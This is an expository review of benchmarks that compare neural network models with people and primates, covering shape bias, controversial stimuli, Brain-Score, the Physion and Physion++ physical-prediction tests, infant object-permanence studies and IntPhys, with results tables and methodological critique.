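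Shape bias does not measure how well an observer uses either cue. A network that names the shape on 80% of images and the texture on 20% has the same shape bias as one that names them on 8% and 2%. A network can even increase its shape bias by getting worse at recognising texture.

The list of permitted answers also affects the results. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks answer with any of their usual labels, the networks named the shape on 4% of the images on average and the texture on 21%. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, the share of shape answers among those naming either shape or texture rises from 16% to 40%, although the networks and images are the same.

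Kim and colleagues propose replacing the cue-conflict test with one that shows shape and texture in separate images. Each image's score is 1 divided by the rank the model gives the correct label, so a label ranked second earns 1/2. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images and 0.49 on the new test, where 0.5 means no preference.

The new figure does not simply correct the old one. The researchers chose ten categories with a distinctive shape and ten with a distinctive texture, partly because networks could recognise them, so a balanced result is less surprising. They also judged the test partly by whether it showed the effects they expected from different training methods. Since no image contains both cues, the test measures how well a network can use each cue alone, not which one it follows when the two conflict.

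### Images on which two models disagree

Cue conflict requires the experimenter to guess which cues matter. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) instead uses the models to determine the images. A controversial stimulus is an image that two models confidently classify differently. At least one of the models must be wrong, and human responses can show which.

Their first experiment used nine models that recognise handwritten digits. On ordinary digits, nearly all such models agree, so the team produced new images as follows:

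1. Choose two models and two digits, for example a 7 for model A and a 3 for model B.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Calculate four numbers: A's probability that the image contains a 7, one minus A's probability that it contains a 3, B's probability that it contains a 3, and one minus B's probability that it contains a 7. The smallest of the four is the image's score.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeat.
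5. Keep the image if its score reaches at least 0.75.

Suppose A gives 0.9 to the 7 and 0.1 to the 3, while B gives 0.8 to the 3 and 0.4 to the 7. The probabilities need not add up to 1, because the models rate each digit separately. The four numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is the lowest, 0.6. The image is not yet controversial enough because B still gives the 7 too high a probability.

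Thirty people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. For each image, they judged how likely it was to contain each of the ten digits, so they could also answer that it contained none. The researchers correlated each person's ratings with each model's probabilities across all images and digits, then averaged the correlations across people.

Most of the models were discriminative: they had learned only to label images. When two such models disagreed about an image, it usually looked like meaningless noise to people, which was evidence against both models. Dujmović and colleagues found something similar with their static-like patterns.

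The best model overall was generative. It learned what images of each digit look like and chose the digit for which a new image was most plausible. When Golan and colleagues showed people images that this model and a discriminative one classified differently, people almost always saw the digit that the generative model had detected.

A second experiment, with 60 people, used seven models and small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and horses. The best model was the Joint Energy Model (JEM), which was trained both to label images and to estimate how typical they were of its training data. JEM has the same network design as one of the discriminative models, so its training may explain its lead. But JEM also adjusted each image in 20 small steps before classifying it, and the other model did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

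In both experiments, every model fell short of the human reliability reference, calculated here by correlating each person's ratings with the average of the others'. The rankings also depended on the images. On ordinary digits, the best model overall predicted human ratings less well than the discriminative models. On ordinary photographs, a discriminative network pretrained on ImageNet predicted them best. Golan and colleagues conclude that no model in either group works as people do, since the right model should predict human ratings best on both kinds of image.

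Controversial images made up 88% of the first experiment, so the overall ranking mostly reflects behaviour on very unusual pictures. Golan and colleagues consider this a strength because many models can fit human labels on familiar images, while strange images reveal each model's assumptions when its training no longer helps. A researcher who wants to predict how people classify ordinary photographs would have reason to prefer a different model.

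The method also takes more work as the number of categories grows. With ten categories, there are 90 ways to assign two different labels to a pair of models. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, there are 999,000, so researchers would have to test a sample of them.

### Testing how a network solves a task

A controlled manipulation can also show whether a network that passes a test has learned the intended ability. *The 3D-PC* (Linsley, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) did this for visual perspective taking, the ability to judge what is visible from another position. Children develop this ability during their first ten years.

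The images show realistic three-dimensional scenes with a green camera and a red ball. In one task, the observer judges whether the camera is closer than the ball. In the other, the observer judges whether an object blocks the camera's view of the ball. Both tasks use the same 94 test images, so a difference in performance between them cannot come from image quality.

Ten people averaged 74.7% on the depth task, and twenty averaged 86.8% on the perspective task. The researchers tested 327 models, most of them through a readout. On the depth task, 15 models were within the margin of error of the human average and three were above it. On the perspective task, where guessing gives about 50%, the best network with a readout scored 53.8%. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 received the same instructions and examples as people and scored between 50% and 52%.

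A readout can use only features that a network already has. The team therefore trained 317 of the networks further on 7,480 images of the same kind, this time changing the networks themselves. Four then reached human accuracy on the perspective task. That result alone would have suggested that those four had learned to take another perspective.

The follow-up test, VPT-Strategy, keeps the viewpoint fixed and moves the green camera and the ball across the scene in small steps. As they pass a large object, the line between them goes from clear to blocked and back to clear. Someone who traces that line should answer correctly, while someone who relies on learned associations between a blocked view and the objects' sizes and positions may be misled.

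People scored 87% on VPT-Strategy, and the best network scored 66%. Linsley and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned a fragile rule based on features such as size and position. Maps of which pixels most affected the networks' answers showed that the networks had located the camera and the ball, so their errors did not come from failing to find the objects.

The drop shows that the networks' method did not transfer well to the new images, but it does not show what that method was. The researchers say they could not work out exactly how the networks used the objects' features. The human score does not prove that people trace a line of sight either, since any method that works on both sets of images would produce it. Only three people took VPT-Strategy, too few for a precise human score. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not show what current models can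 do.

### Brain-Score and ranking by prediction

Each of these experiments tests a specific idea about how a system recognises things. Another approach ranks models by how well they predict measurements of people and animals. The most prominent example is the public ranking that Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues introduced in *Brain-Score* (2018).

*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) explains that an early version averaged four scores. Two measured how well a network predicts the activity of neurons in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), areas of the macaque brain that process objects. The third concerned when IT activity reveals an object's category. The fourth compared the network's choices with human choices on the same images.

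To score how well a network predicts neurons' responses, researchers show it the images the monkeys saw. They use some of the images to fit a formula that predicts each neuron's response from activity inside the network. They then apply the formula to the remaining images and correlate predicted and actual responses for each neuron. The score is the median correlation across neurons.

Brain-Score grew over time and used 33 benchmarks for a competition that ended in March 2022, according to *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022). By then it also covered V1 and V2, which process images before V4 does.

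In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (2020), Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues argue for a shared platform that makes it easy to test every model on every experiment. Vision scientists had long built a separate model for each brain area or type of behaviour, and a model could succeed on one experiment without anyone testing it on the others. The platform's public ranking rewards models that explain many results at once. The researchers hoped the platform would do for brain models what ImageNet had done for computer vision.

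To enter, a model must accept images as input, attempt the same tasks as the participants, and come with a specified mapping from its parts to brain areas. These requirements make its predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. The 2020 version weighted every benchmark equally because the researchers thought any other weighting would be arbitrary at that stage.

They also expected developers to tune models to the benchmarks. They proposed limiting how often a team could see its score, checking predictions on data not used for fitting, and continually adding experiments. They would count a model as a success if it eventually fitted all the benchmarks and also predicted new ones.

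Researchers still have some flexibility in how they match a network to the brain. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* used the same data to choose the network layer for each brain area and to score the match, so it also checked the results on private data.

### The case for manipulation

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers et al., 2022) argues that a model can predict well using features that people do not use. Suppose a neuron responds to the shape of a cat. In ordinary photographs, cat shapes come with cat fur, so a network that detects only fur can predict when the neuron will respond. The network would keep predicting correctly on more photographs of this kind, so revealing its mistake takes a different image, such as a cat with elephant skin. The neuron should respond to the cat's shape, but the network should predict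 no response because there is no fur.

Checking predictions on new images does not separate rival explanations if the same cues also occur together in those images. Bowers and colleagues want benchmarks to test hypotheses by manipulating stimuli, as psychologists do. Members of the group later released MindSet: Vision, a toolbox of images for testing networks on 30 findings from psychology, including visual illusions. For example, a researcher could fit a readout that estimates the length of plain lines, then test it on lines with arrowheads that make them look longer or shorter to people.

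Wichmann and Geirhos object to rankings for a related reason. They argue that a single rank cannot capture both how well a model predicts and how much it helps scientists understand what it predicts. Rankings also favour small, quick gains over new ideas, which often do worse at first. But Wichmann and Geirhos accept that human vision may be too complex for any simple model to predict well, in which case a model that is hard to understand may be unavoidable.

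Supporters of Brain-Score can answer that it could include manipulated stimuli. Schrimpf and colleagues say they welcome any relevant benchmark and hope experimenters will earn credit for showing where all current models fail. This answers the complaint about which images are used, but leaves a disagreement about averaging. If a manipulation became one of 34 equally weighted benchmarks, failing it completely would lower a model's average score by at most about 3% of the maximum. Bowers and colleagues would take the same failure as evidence that the model works in the wrong way. Readers can look at the failed benchmark separately, but a ranking by average score gives it little weight. Many neighbouring ranks are also too uncertain to separate models, as Klein and colleagues found for human-like errors.

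In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) accept much of the criticism but attribute the problems to training data and objectives rather than to network design, which they say Bowers and colleagues blame.

The evidence comes from ClickMe, an online game in which people mark the parts of a picture that help identify the object. The game has covered about a quarter of ImageNet. People marked animals' faces and cars' wheels and headlights. In a picture of a hare, they marked the head, while a vision transformer relied on background features such as grass. When the researchers added the human markings to the training of existing networks, the features the networks relied on became significantly more like the ones people marked.

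This shows that training can correct at least part of the mismatch without a new design. It is less clear whether the networks now recognise objects as people do, because a network can use the right part of a picture in the wrong way. Manipulated images would be a good way to test this. Linsley and Serre also make the practical argument that improving networks is the most promising course, because no other kind of model yet rivals human performance on visual tasks.

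In another published reply, Golan and colleagues argue that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, not a single hypothesis. On this view, ResNet-50's failure on a psychological test counts against only ResNet-50. The reply is persuasive about what one experiment can refute, but it makes it harder to say what would count against neural networks in general, since researchers can always build another one.

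### Accuracy and likeness to people

The dispute matters more because networks do not automatically become more like people as they become more accurate. In the first Brain-Score results, networks that were better at ImageNet also tended to score higher, but the relationship weakened once their accuracy with one guess per image reached about 70%. Linsley and Serre report that the match between the features important to people and to networks has begun to fall as ImageNet accuracy rises. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre found that resemblance to primates on three benchmarks had levelled off, and in some cases declined, as networks reached or passed human accuracy.

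Other recent results show a closer match. When Burgert and colleagues weakened the cues, CLIP lost accuracy in almost the same pattern as people. The strongest general-purpose models of 2026 also made very human-like errors on Athreya and Malladi's silhouettes. But silhouettes contain no texture or colour, so these errors cannot show which cues the models would follow in an ordinary photograph.

Even within one experiment, the more accurate model can be less like people. On the unaltered photographs used by Burgert and colleagues, the basic ResNet-50 scored 95.4% and CLIP 93.6%, but CLIP responded far more like people when the researchers disrupted local shape. The accuracy comparison favours ResNet-50 because the researchers chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. The difference in the two networks' responses to disruption is probably too large for that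 choice to explain, and it appeared only when the researchers altered the images.

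## Physion: predicting what will happen in a scene

The tests described so far are about what a still picture shows. Bear, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced the Physion benchmark, in which people and models watch the first 1.5 seconds of a video and predict whether two marked objects will touch. At the time, models that worked from video did much worse than people. By 2026, one such model was within about a percentage point of people, but it often got different videos wrong than they did.

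### Why the question is about contact

In robotics, researchers often judge a video model by how closely its predicted frames match the real ones, or by how accurately it predicts each object's path. Bear and colleagues rejected both as shared measures for people and models, because only an observer with near-perfect knowledge of a scene could predict every detail of what happens next. People seem to simulate a simplified version of the scene, yet still predict the important events.

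These measures also exclude many models, because scoring pixels requires a model that generates images, and scoring object paths requires one that represents separate objects.

Psychologists usually ask about a single event, such as whether a tower of blocks will fall. Physion uses the question of whether one object will touch another because it works for many different scenes. Depending on the scene, the answer can show whether a tower fell, a bowl held a ball or a ring was attached to a post. Any model that can produce a yes or no can take the test, though it may answer correctly while being wrong about how the event unfolds.

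### The videos

The team made the videos with ThreeDWorld, a program that simulates and draws three-dimensional scenes. There are eight scenarios:

- **Dominoes:** blocks may knock one another over in sequence.
- **Support:** a stack of objects may fall.
- **Collide:** two objects may run into each other.
- **Contain:** a container may hold an object in place.
- **Drop:** an object falls and may bounce.
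- **Link:** one object is attached to another, which limits its movement.
- **Roll:** an object rolls or slides across a surface.
- **Drape:** a cloth falls over other objects.

The scenes use simple toy blocks instead of everyday objects because an observer who knows, for example, that cups usually stand on tables could rely on that knowledge instead of working out how the objects will move. The camera angle, colours, textures and background vary at random, and some scenes include distracting objects that play no part in the action.

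Each full video lasts 5 to 10 seconds. Each scenario has 150 test videos, and the two marked objects touch in exactly half of them, so an observer who always answers "yes" scores 50%.

### One trial for a person

A cross appears on the screen for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The first frame of the video then appears for 2 seconds while a red patch flashes over one object and a yellow patch over another. The patches disappear, the first 1.5 seconds of the video play, and the screen clears. The participant clicks "YES" or "NO" to predict whether the two objects will touch, and gets no feedback.

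Bear and colleagues recruited 800 people online, 100 for each scenario, and each person judged all 150 videos of their scenario. Everyone first did ten practice trials, in which they saw the whole video and learned whether they had been right. The practice scenes had no distracting objects and nothing blocking the view.

The team excluded 112 participants under a preregistered plan. The plan excluded anyone who gave the same answer more than 12 times in a row, alternated between "yes" and "no" for 24 trials, or got fewer than four practice trials right. It also excluded people who were far less accurate or far slower than the others in their scenario. Removing people for low accuracy raises the human average, but a later reanalysis suggests the effect here was probably small.

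### One trial for a model

A model that works from video does the task in three steps:

1. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, called features.
2. A dynamics predictor uses the features seen so far to predict those of the next moment. It repeats this step to produce a simulated future.
3. A readout converts all the features into a probability that the objects will touch.

The readout is a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total *s*, and calculates:

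probability of contact = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. The researchers found the weights using another 1,000 videos per scenario, each labelled with the right answer, without changing the encoder or predictor.

Before that, the dynamics predictors and some of the encoders had learned from 2,000 further videos per scenario, which had no marked objects or contact labels. Other encoders had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers varied which videos the models trained on and which features the readout received:

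| What varied | Version | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training videos | All eight scenarios | Whether one model can handle many kinds of scene |
| Training videos | All except the tested scenario | Whether training carries over to a new kind of scene |
| Training videos | Only the tested scenario | Whether specialising helps |
| Readout's input | First 1.5 seconds | How much the visible opening gives away |
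| Readout's input | First 1.5 seconds and the simulated future | Whether the model's own predictions help |
| Readout's input | The whole video | Whether the features reveal a contact that is on the screen |

Three other models received the simulator's own record of the scene instead of video. This record represents each object as a cloud of particles with exact positions and speeds. One model, DPI-Net, passes information between neighbouring particles, predicts how each will move, and repeats these steps to simulate the future. Its prediction is "yes" if particles from the two objects end up within a set distance of each other, so it needs no fitted readout.

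### Results in 2021

People scored well above chance in every scenario. The table compares them with DPI-Net and with the most accurate video model, which used DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

| Scenario | People | DeiT | DPI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 69.3% | 66.4% | 71.5% |
| Support | 76.3% | 68.7% | 62.6% |
| Collide | 80.9% | 68.1% | 85.0% |
| Contain | 76.7% | 66.9% | 71.1% |
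| Drop | 74.4% | 61.4% | 75.5% |
| Link | 64.3% | 59.2% | 65.7% |
| Roll | 88.3% | 61.6% | 78.9% |
| Drape | 67.8% | 60.8% | 55.6% |
| Average | 74.8% | 64.1% | 70.7% |

The paper's text reports a human average of 71%, but its scores for the eight scenarios average almost 75%. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, reanalysed 120,450 human responses to the same videos and found an average of 74.2%. All 800 recruits together would have given about that many responses, so the reanalysis probably includes the people the original team excluded.

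The models' scores in the table appear to be averages over the three kinds of training. When DPI-Net trained on all eight scenarios, its overall accuracy reached the human level.

The video models that learned only from Physion's own videos did worse than DeiT. One of them, C-SWM, is designed to split a scene into objects and averaged 58%. The ImageNet encoders had never learned to predict motion, so their lead suggests that good visual features matter a lot for this task. But these encoders also differed from the other models in design.

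Adding the simulated future to the readout did not make the video models more accurate, so their success came from something in the first 1.5 seconds. This may have been useful physical information, such as the objects' shapes and positions, or a shortcut, such as recognizing a kind of tower that usually falls. With the whole video, accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points, so the features carried some information about contact. The models still missed many contacts that the video showed.

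Leaving the tested scenario out of training mattered little for the video models and somewhat more for the particle models. When DPI-Net trained on a single scenario, almost any scenario prepared it for Collide, but it did poorly on Dominoes, Support and Drape unless it had trained on the same scenario it was tested on.

Bear and colleagues also compared the models' answers with people's on each video, using correlation and Cohen's kappa. More accurate models agreed more with people, but no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another.

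Part of the link between accuracy and agreement is automatic, because the team calculated kappa on "yes" and "no" answers rather than on whether each answer was right, as is done for error consistency. Suppose two observers have accuracies *p* and *q*, make unrelated errors, and each is equally accurate whether or not the objects touch. On a balanced test, the kappa between their answers is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). For a person who is right 75% of the time, kappa rises from 0.05 with a model that scores 55% to 0.25 with one that scores 75%, even though the errors are unrelated in both cases.

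The particle models' results are more informative because these models were about as accurate as people but agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

### Videos on which most people are wrong

On about 10% of the test videos, fewer than a third of people gave the right answer. Random guessing would have done better, so most people were making the same mistake. In some of these videos, objects hid much of the scene. In others, the outcome depended on a tiny detail, such as whether a block teetering on an edge would tip over.

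Suppose a ball rolls towards the edge of a table and stops just short. If most balls that look like this one fall, "it will fall" is the best prediction from the visible evidence, even though it is wrong. An observer who cannot see the detail that determines the outcome cannot reliably predict it, so a perfect score may be impossible for both people and video models.

These videos are useful because they distinguish people from a model that is equally accurate but uses different information. DPI-Net's predictions did not correlate with people's on these videos. The model receives the exact position of every object, including those hidden from view, and simulates a single future, so its predictions for a near miss and a hit are quite different.

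Bear and colleagues suggest adding noise to the particle models. A program could run the simulation 100 times, shifting the ball's starting position slightly at random each time. If the ball fell in 80 of the runs, the program would report an 80% chance of a fall, similar to a group in which 80% of people expect one. Earlier studies found that noisy simulators matched human judgements well in single scenarios, but the team did not test the idea on Physion.

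### How equal the test conditions were

People had ten practice trials with feedback, while each readout learned from 1,000 labelled videos per scenario. Bear and colleagues used readouts so that the benchmark would not be limited to models built for predicting contact. A model trained for something else might still have learned about the physical world, but unlike people, who can read the instructions, it needs a readout to produce an answer.

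The labelled videos came from the same simulator settings as the test videos, so a readout could learn regularities that people would not pick up from ten practice trials, such as which arrangements usually end in contact. The video models did worse than people despite this advantage, which strengthens the 2021 conclusion. The advantage also makes a later tie with people less impressive.

The particle models had information that nobody can get from a video. The team included them to separate working out what is in a scene from predicting how it will change. They argued that if models given the true state of the scene match people, the main problem for video models is seeing the scene correctly.

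The results only partly support this. The simulator computed each outcome from the state of the scene, so a perfect predictor with the same information would be right on nearly every video. DPI-Net was wrong on at least a quarter of them. People were as accurate with an incomplete view of the scene, so they may well be better at the prediction itself. DPI-Net was also trained on the objects' true future positions, so its more complete information about the scene is not the only reason it did better than the video models.

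The two objects were also marked differently for people and models. People saw red and yellow patches on the first frame only and had to remember which objects they had covered. For models, the objects were red and yellow throughout, because most vision models cannot take a separate map of where each object is. The permanent colours probably gave the video models a small advantage, since a person who lost track of an object had to guess.

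### Physion++ and hidden properties

In the original Physion videos, objects do not differ in density or bounciness, so an observer can rely on their shapes and positions. *Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses videos in which the outcome also depends on properties that a still picture does not show. Suppose a domino falls against a second one. The second domino topples onto a yellow mat if it is light but stays upright if it is much heavier, and the two cases look the same until the dominoes collide.

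The nine scenarios cover mass, friction, elasticity (how well an object bounces) and deformability (how easily it changes shape). An object's behaviour early in the video reveals the property. In many scenarios, this first event leaves the objects in the wrong place for the prediction, as when dominoes have already fallen. A curtain then slides across the scene, the objects move behind it, and the curtain opens again. The two target objects flash red and yellow, the scene plays briefly, and the observer predicts whether they will touch.

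The test videos come in pairs. The two videos in a pair look identical at the start of the prediction phase, but they differ in the hidden property and in the outcome. Someone who ignores the property gives the same answer to both and gets exactly one right, for a score of 50%.

Tung and colleagues tested 200 people, 50 for each property. Each person had four practice trials and then judged 32 videos, never both from the same pair. They were right about 60% of the time, which is above chance. The researchers didn't test people without the opening event, so this result doesn't show how much people learned from it.

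The researchers did run that check on the models, by cutting the opening event from the videos:

| Model | With the opening event | Without it | With the outcome shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotFormer, the best video model | 56.7% | 56.2% | 65.1% |
| DPI-Net | 60.2% | 57.5% | 92.2% |

The other video models scored 53% to 56% on the standard videos. Removing the opening event hardly changed the results, so these models were probably not using it to infer the hidden properties. Even when the video showed the outcome, SlotFormer answered incorrectly about a third of the time.

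DPI-Net did benefit from the opening event when the hidden property was mass, scoring 75.9% with it and 60.1% without it. The researchers suggest the model may have learned to infer mass, but they also say it received the hidden properties as input. If it did, it had nothing to infer, and the improvement must have another cause.

The paper's abstract describes a "huge gap" between all models and people. The accuracy gap was only 3 to 7 percentage points for the video models, and DPI-Net was as accurate as people. The weak correlation between each model's answers and people's is stronger evidence of a difference. The highest correlation was 0.12, for SlotFormer, compared with 0.37 between two halves of the participants.

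The human correlation is low partly because each video had only about eight human responses, whereas the original Physion videos had about 100. The models also did worse than people on videos that people found easy and better on those that people found hard, which the researchers took as a sign that models make predictions differently. But they chose the hard videos because people had done badly on them, so any observer whose errors were unrelated to people's would look better there. With about eight responses per video, some videos probably seemed hard only because several people happened to guess wrong.

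### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent models come closer to people on both tests. Li, Zheng and colleagues fitted readouts to three encoders of equal size. In *PhysMind*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models the question in words, without fitting a readout, using 384 Physion++ videos of rigid objects. They also tested their own system, PhysMind, which builds a simulation from the video.

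| Observer | Test | Fitted readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Physion | No | 74.2% |
| V-JEPA2 | Physion | Yes | 73.2% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Physion | Yes | 67.7% |
| DINOv2 | Physion | Yes | 66.9% |
| People | Physion++ | No | about 60% |
| V-JEPA2 | Physion++ | Yes | 70.4% |
| PhysMind | Physion++, rigid objects | No | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Physion++, rigid objects | No | 58.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Physion++, rigid objects | No | 51.6% |

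V-JEPA2 learned from ordinary videos by predicting the features of parts hidden from it. DINOv2 learned from still images and processes each frame separately, yet it was right on two thirds of the Physion videos.

Some of the progress since 2021 comes from more flexible readouts. The original readouts could only take a weighted sum of features, while the 2026 versions were small four-layer networks fitted on about 8,000 labelled videos. V-JEPA2's readouts were right on 90.6% of the videos used to fit them but only 73.2% of the test videos, so some of what they learned did not carry over to new videos.

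V-JEPA2 and people had almost the same overall accuracy but did well on different scenes. V-JEPA2 was 11.8 percentage points more accurate than people on Link, but 11.8 points less accurate on Roll and 10.5 points less accurate on Dominoes. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model does well when the layout of a scene is enough to predict the outcome, and less well when an observer has to follow a chain of events. Other results don't fit this explanation as neatly, since the model was also slightly ahead on collisions and on towers that may fall. The researchers also warn that some Roll videos are sensitive to how the scene was drawn.

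To compare answers video by video, they fitted eight readouts to V-JEPA2 from different random starting points and took the majority answer. This answer differed from the human majority on 26.4% of the videos. The majority answers of two random halves of the participants differed on only 4.8%, so chance variation among participants cannot explain the model's disagreement with people.

The 4.8% figure understates how often two people disagree, because taking the majority of about 50 people removes most individual mistakes. People were right on 74.2% of all videos and on 30.7% of the hardest fifth, where most people were wrong. From these published figures, a rough estimate is that a typical person disagreed with the majority on about 18% of videos. By this estimate, V-JEPA2 still disagreed with the majority more often than a typical person did, but the gap is much smaller than the comparison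 with 4.8% suggests.

The researchers also used the simulator's record of each scene to look for what predicts the disagreement. Facts visible in the opening, such as the objects' speeds, did not predict it. Facts about what happened afterwards, such as the time of contact, predicted it somewhat. This fits the idea that the model and people differ in how they predict what happens next. The support is weak, as the researchers acknowledge, because facts about the outcome are correlated with the right answer.

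A stricter test is to fit the readout on all scenarios but one and then test it on the one left out. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-JEPA*, did this with a later version of V-JEPA. They trained one copy on videos alone and another on the same videos with measurements such as a car's speed or the angles of a person's joints. The two copies were about equally accurate when the readout was fitted on every scenario, but the copy trained with measurements was ahead by about 3 percentage points when the tested scenario was left out. Fitting the readout on every scenario can thus hide a difference in how well the models' features carry over to new kinds of scene.

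Physion scores from different papers are often not comparable. Li, Zhang and colleagues used seven scenarios from Physion v1.5, a revised version. *VideoREPA* (2025) describes this version as having better rendering and more plausible physics, and reports results for only two scenarios, Roll and Contain. *MiMaAlign* (2026) reports results for these two plus Link and Dominoes. People found Roll the easiest of the original eight scenarios and Link the hardest, so the choice of scenarios changes the human average considerably. The 2021 human responses are for the original videos and may not hold for re-rendered ones.

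On Physion++, V-JEPA2 was about 10 points more accurate than the people tested in 2023. Its answers differed from the human majority on 50.1% of the videos, about as often as two unrelated sets of answers would. With so few responses per video, the human majority is unreliable, so this figure probably exaggerates the difference. Its accuracy does not show that V-JEPA2 infers hidden properties. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to test it without the opening event, as Tung and colleagues did with the earlier models.

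PhysMind tries to predict what will happen by simulating the scene. It reconstructs each object in three dimensions, tracks its movement, and finds the friction, bounciness and relative masses that best explain what happened. It then simulates the motion past the end of the video, and a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, uses the result to answer. Gemini-3-Flash scored 8 points lower when it answered directly from the video. PhysMind beat GPT-5.5 by only six videos out of 384, too few to show which is better.

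Yang and colleagues also counted the pairs on which a model got both videos right. GPT-5.5 did so on 22.4% of pairs, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing. However, the two scores together suggest that it picked up some of the hidden properties but usually missed the difference between the two videos. It gave the same answer to both videos in 137 of the 192 pairs, which guarantees exactly one right answer per pair. It gave different answers in the other 55 pairs and got both videos right in 43 of them, where guessing would have produced about 27.

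The models might also have lost track of which objects the question was about, because the red and yellow marks appear only briefly. Yang and colleagues retested several models, though not GPT-5.5, with the marks on the objects throughout. Gemini-3-Flash improved from 51.6% to 54.2% and the others did not improve, so the brief marks do not explain most of the low scores.

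## Testing surprise at impossible events

The task in Physion is to predict whether two objects will touch, so people need instructions and most video models need a fitted readout. Babies cannot follow instructions or report what they expect, so psychologists often study them with a method called violation of expectation. They show an infant a possible event and a very similar impossible one, and time how long the infant looks at each. If the infant looks longer at the impossible event, this suggests that the event violated an expectation the infant already had. Researchers have adapted this method to test video models, using prediction error in place of looking time.

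### The rotating screen

The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months do not lift a cloth to get an attractive toy hidden under it. He concluded that they lack object permanence, the understanding that objects still exist when out of sight. But infants of that age have trouble combining two actions, such as lifting a cloth and then grasping a toy, so their failure to search may reflect a limit on performance rather than competence.

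Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, tested 21 infants on a task that required only looking. Each infant sat on a parent's lap and watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. This continued until the infant's looking times had fallen by at least half, the criterion for habituation.

The experimenters then put a yellow box behind the screen and alternated between two events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it after 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box had vanished, then returned to reveal the box in the same place. A one-way mirror produced the illusion by switching the infant's view to an identical screen with no box behind it.

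Habituated infants often prefer something new, and the shorter swing was the new movement, so an infant who had forgotten the box should have looked longer at the possible event. Instead, the infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials. In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood to one side, so both movements were possible, and the infants had no overall preference. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden object still exists and that solid objects cannot pass through each other.

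### The dispute over longer looking

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, suggested that the infants had preferred the familiar movement. An infant who has not finished taking in the full swing may want to see more of it, whether or not there is a box. To distinguish this preference from surprise, they habituated three groups of 12 infants to different events and tested all the infants on the same four events. The table gives average looking times in seconds.

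| Habituated to | Full swing, no block | Short swing, block | Full swing "through" block | Short swing, no block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full swing, no block | 11.0 | 18.7 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Short swing, block | 20.4 | 10.4 | 18.9 | 16.4 |
| Full swing "through" block | 13.3 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 20.1 |

In every row, infants looked least at the event they had already seen and most at the event in which both the swing and the block changed. A statistical model based on these changes fitted the data well, and adding whether the event was impossible did not improve the fit.

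The first row shows a repeat of the 1985 comparison. Infants looked longer at the possible event (18.7 seconds) than at the impossible one (13.9 seconds), the reverse of the original result, though the difference was not statistically significant. Seven of the 12 infants preferred the new swing and five preferred the familiar one, so the group average depends on how many infants with each preference are in the sample.

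This weakens the 1985 interpretation without refuting it. Twelve infants is a small group, and their first test trial always showed the short swing, which would lengthen looking times for that swing if infants look longest at the start. The statistical model adjusts for trial order, but the averages in the table do not. A general preference for the full swing should also have appeared in the 1985 control experiment, but it appeared only briefly, among infants who saw the full swing first.

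Later researchers have tried to find better measures than total looking time. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, found that six-month-olds looked longer both when an experimenter secretly switched an object and when the infants saw a new one. But social looking, in which an infant turns to look at another person, increased more after the secret switch.

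Psychologists still disagree about the method as a whole. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool that researchers have used in thousands of studies. Paulus (2022) argues that it relies on too many questionable assumptions and that infant psychology should abandon it.

### IntPhys: matched videos and a plausibility score

*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) is a version of this test for machines. It covers object permanence, shape constancy (rigid objects keep their shape) and continuity (objects do not jump from place to place). A model watches a short computer-generated video and gives it a single plausibility score.

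The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a screen rises in front of one or two objects, then drops to reveal one or two. The number stays the same in the two possible videos and changes in the two impossible ones. The researchers made all four by joining the same two beginnings to the same two endings, so the two possible videos together contain exactly the same frames as the two impossible ones.

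This design removes many shortcuts. Suppose a program favours pictures with more objects, giving a video *a* points for starting with two objects and *b* points for ending with two. The possible videos score 0 and *a* + *b*, and the impossible ones score *a* and *b*. Both pairs total *a* + *b*, so favouring more objects gives the program no advantage. A program can beat chance only if its scores depend on how a video's ending relates to its beginning.

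The training videos show only possible events. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) explains that a model trained on impossible ones might learn to detect them by some statistical feature unrelated to physics.

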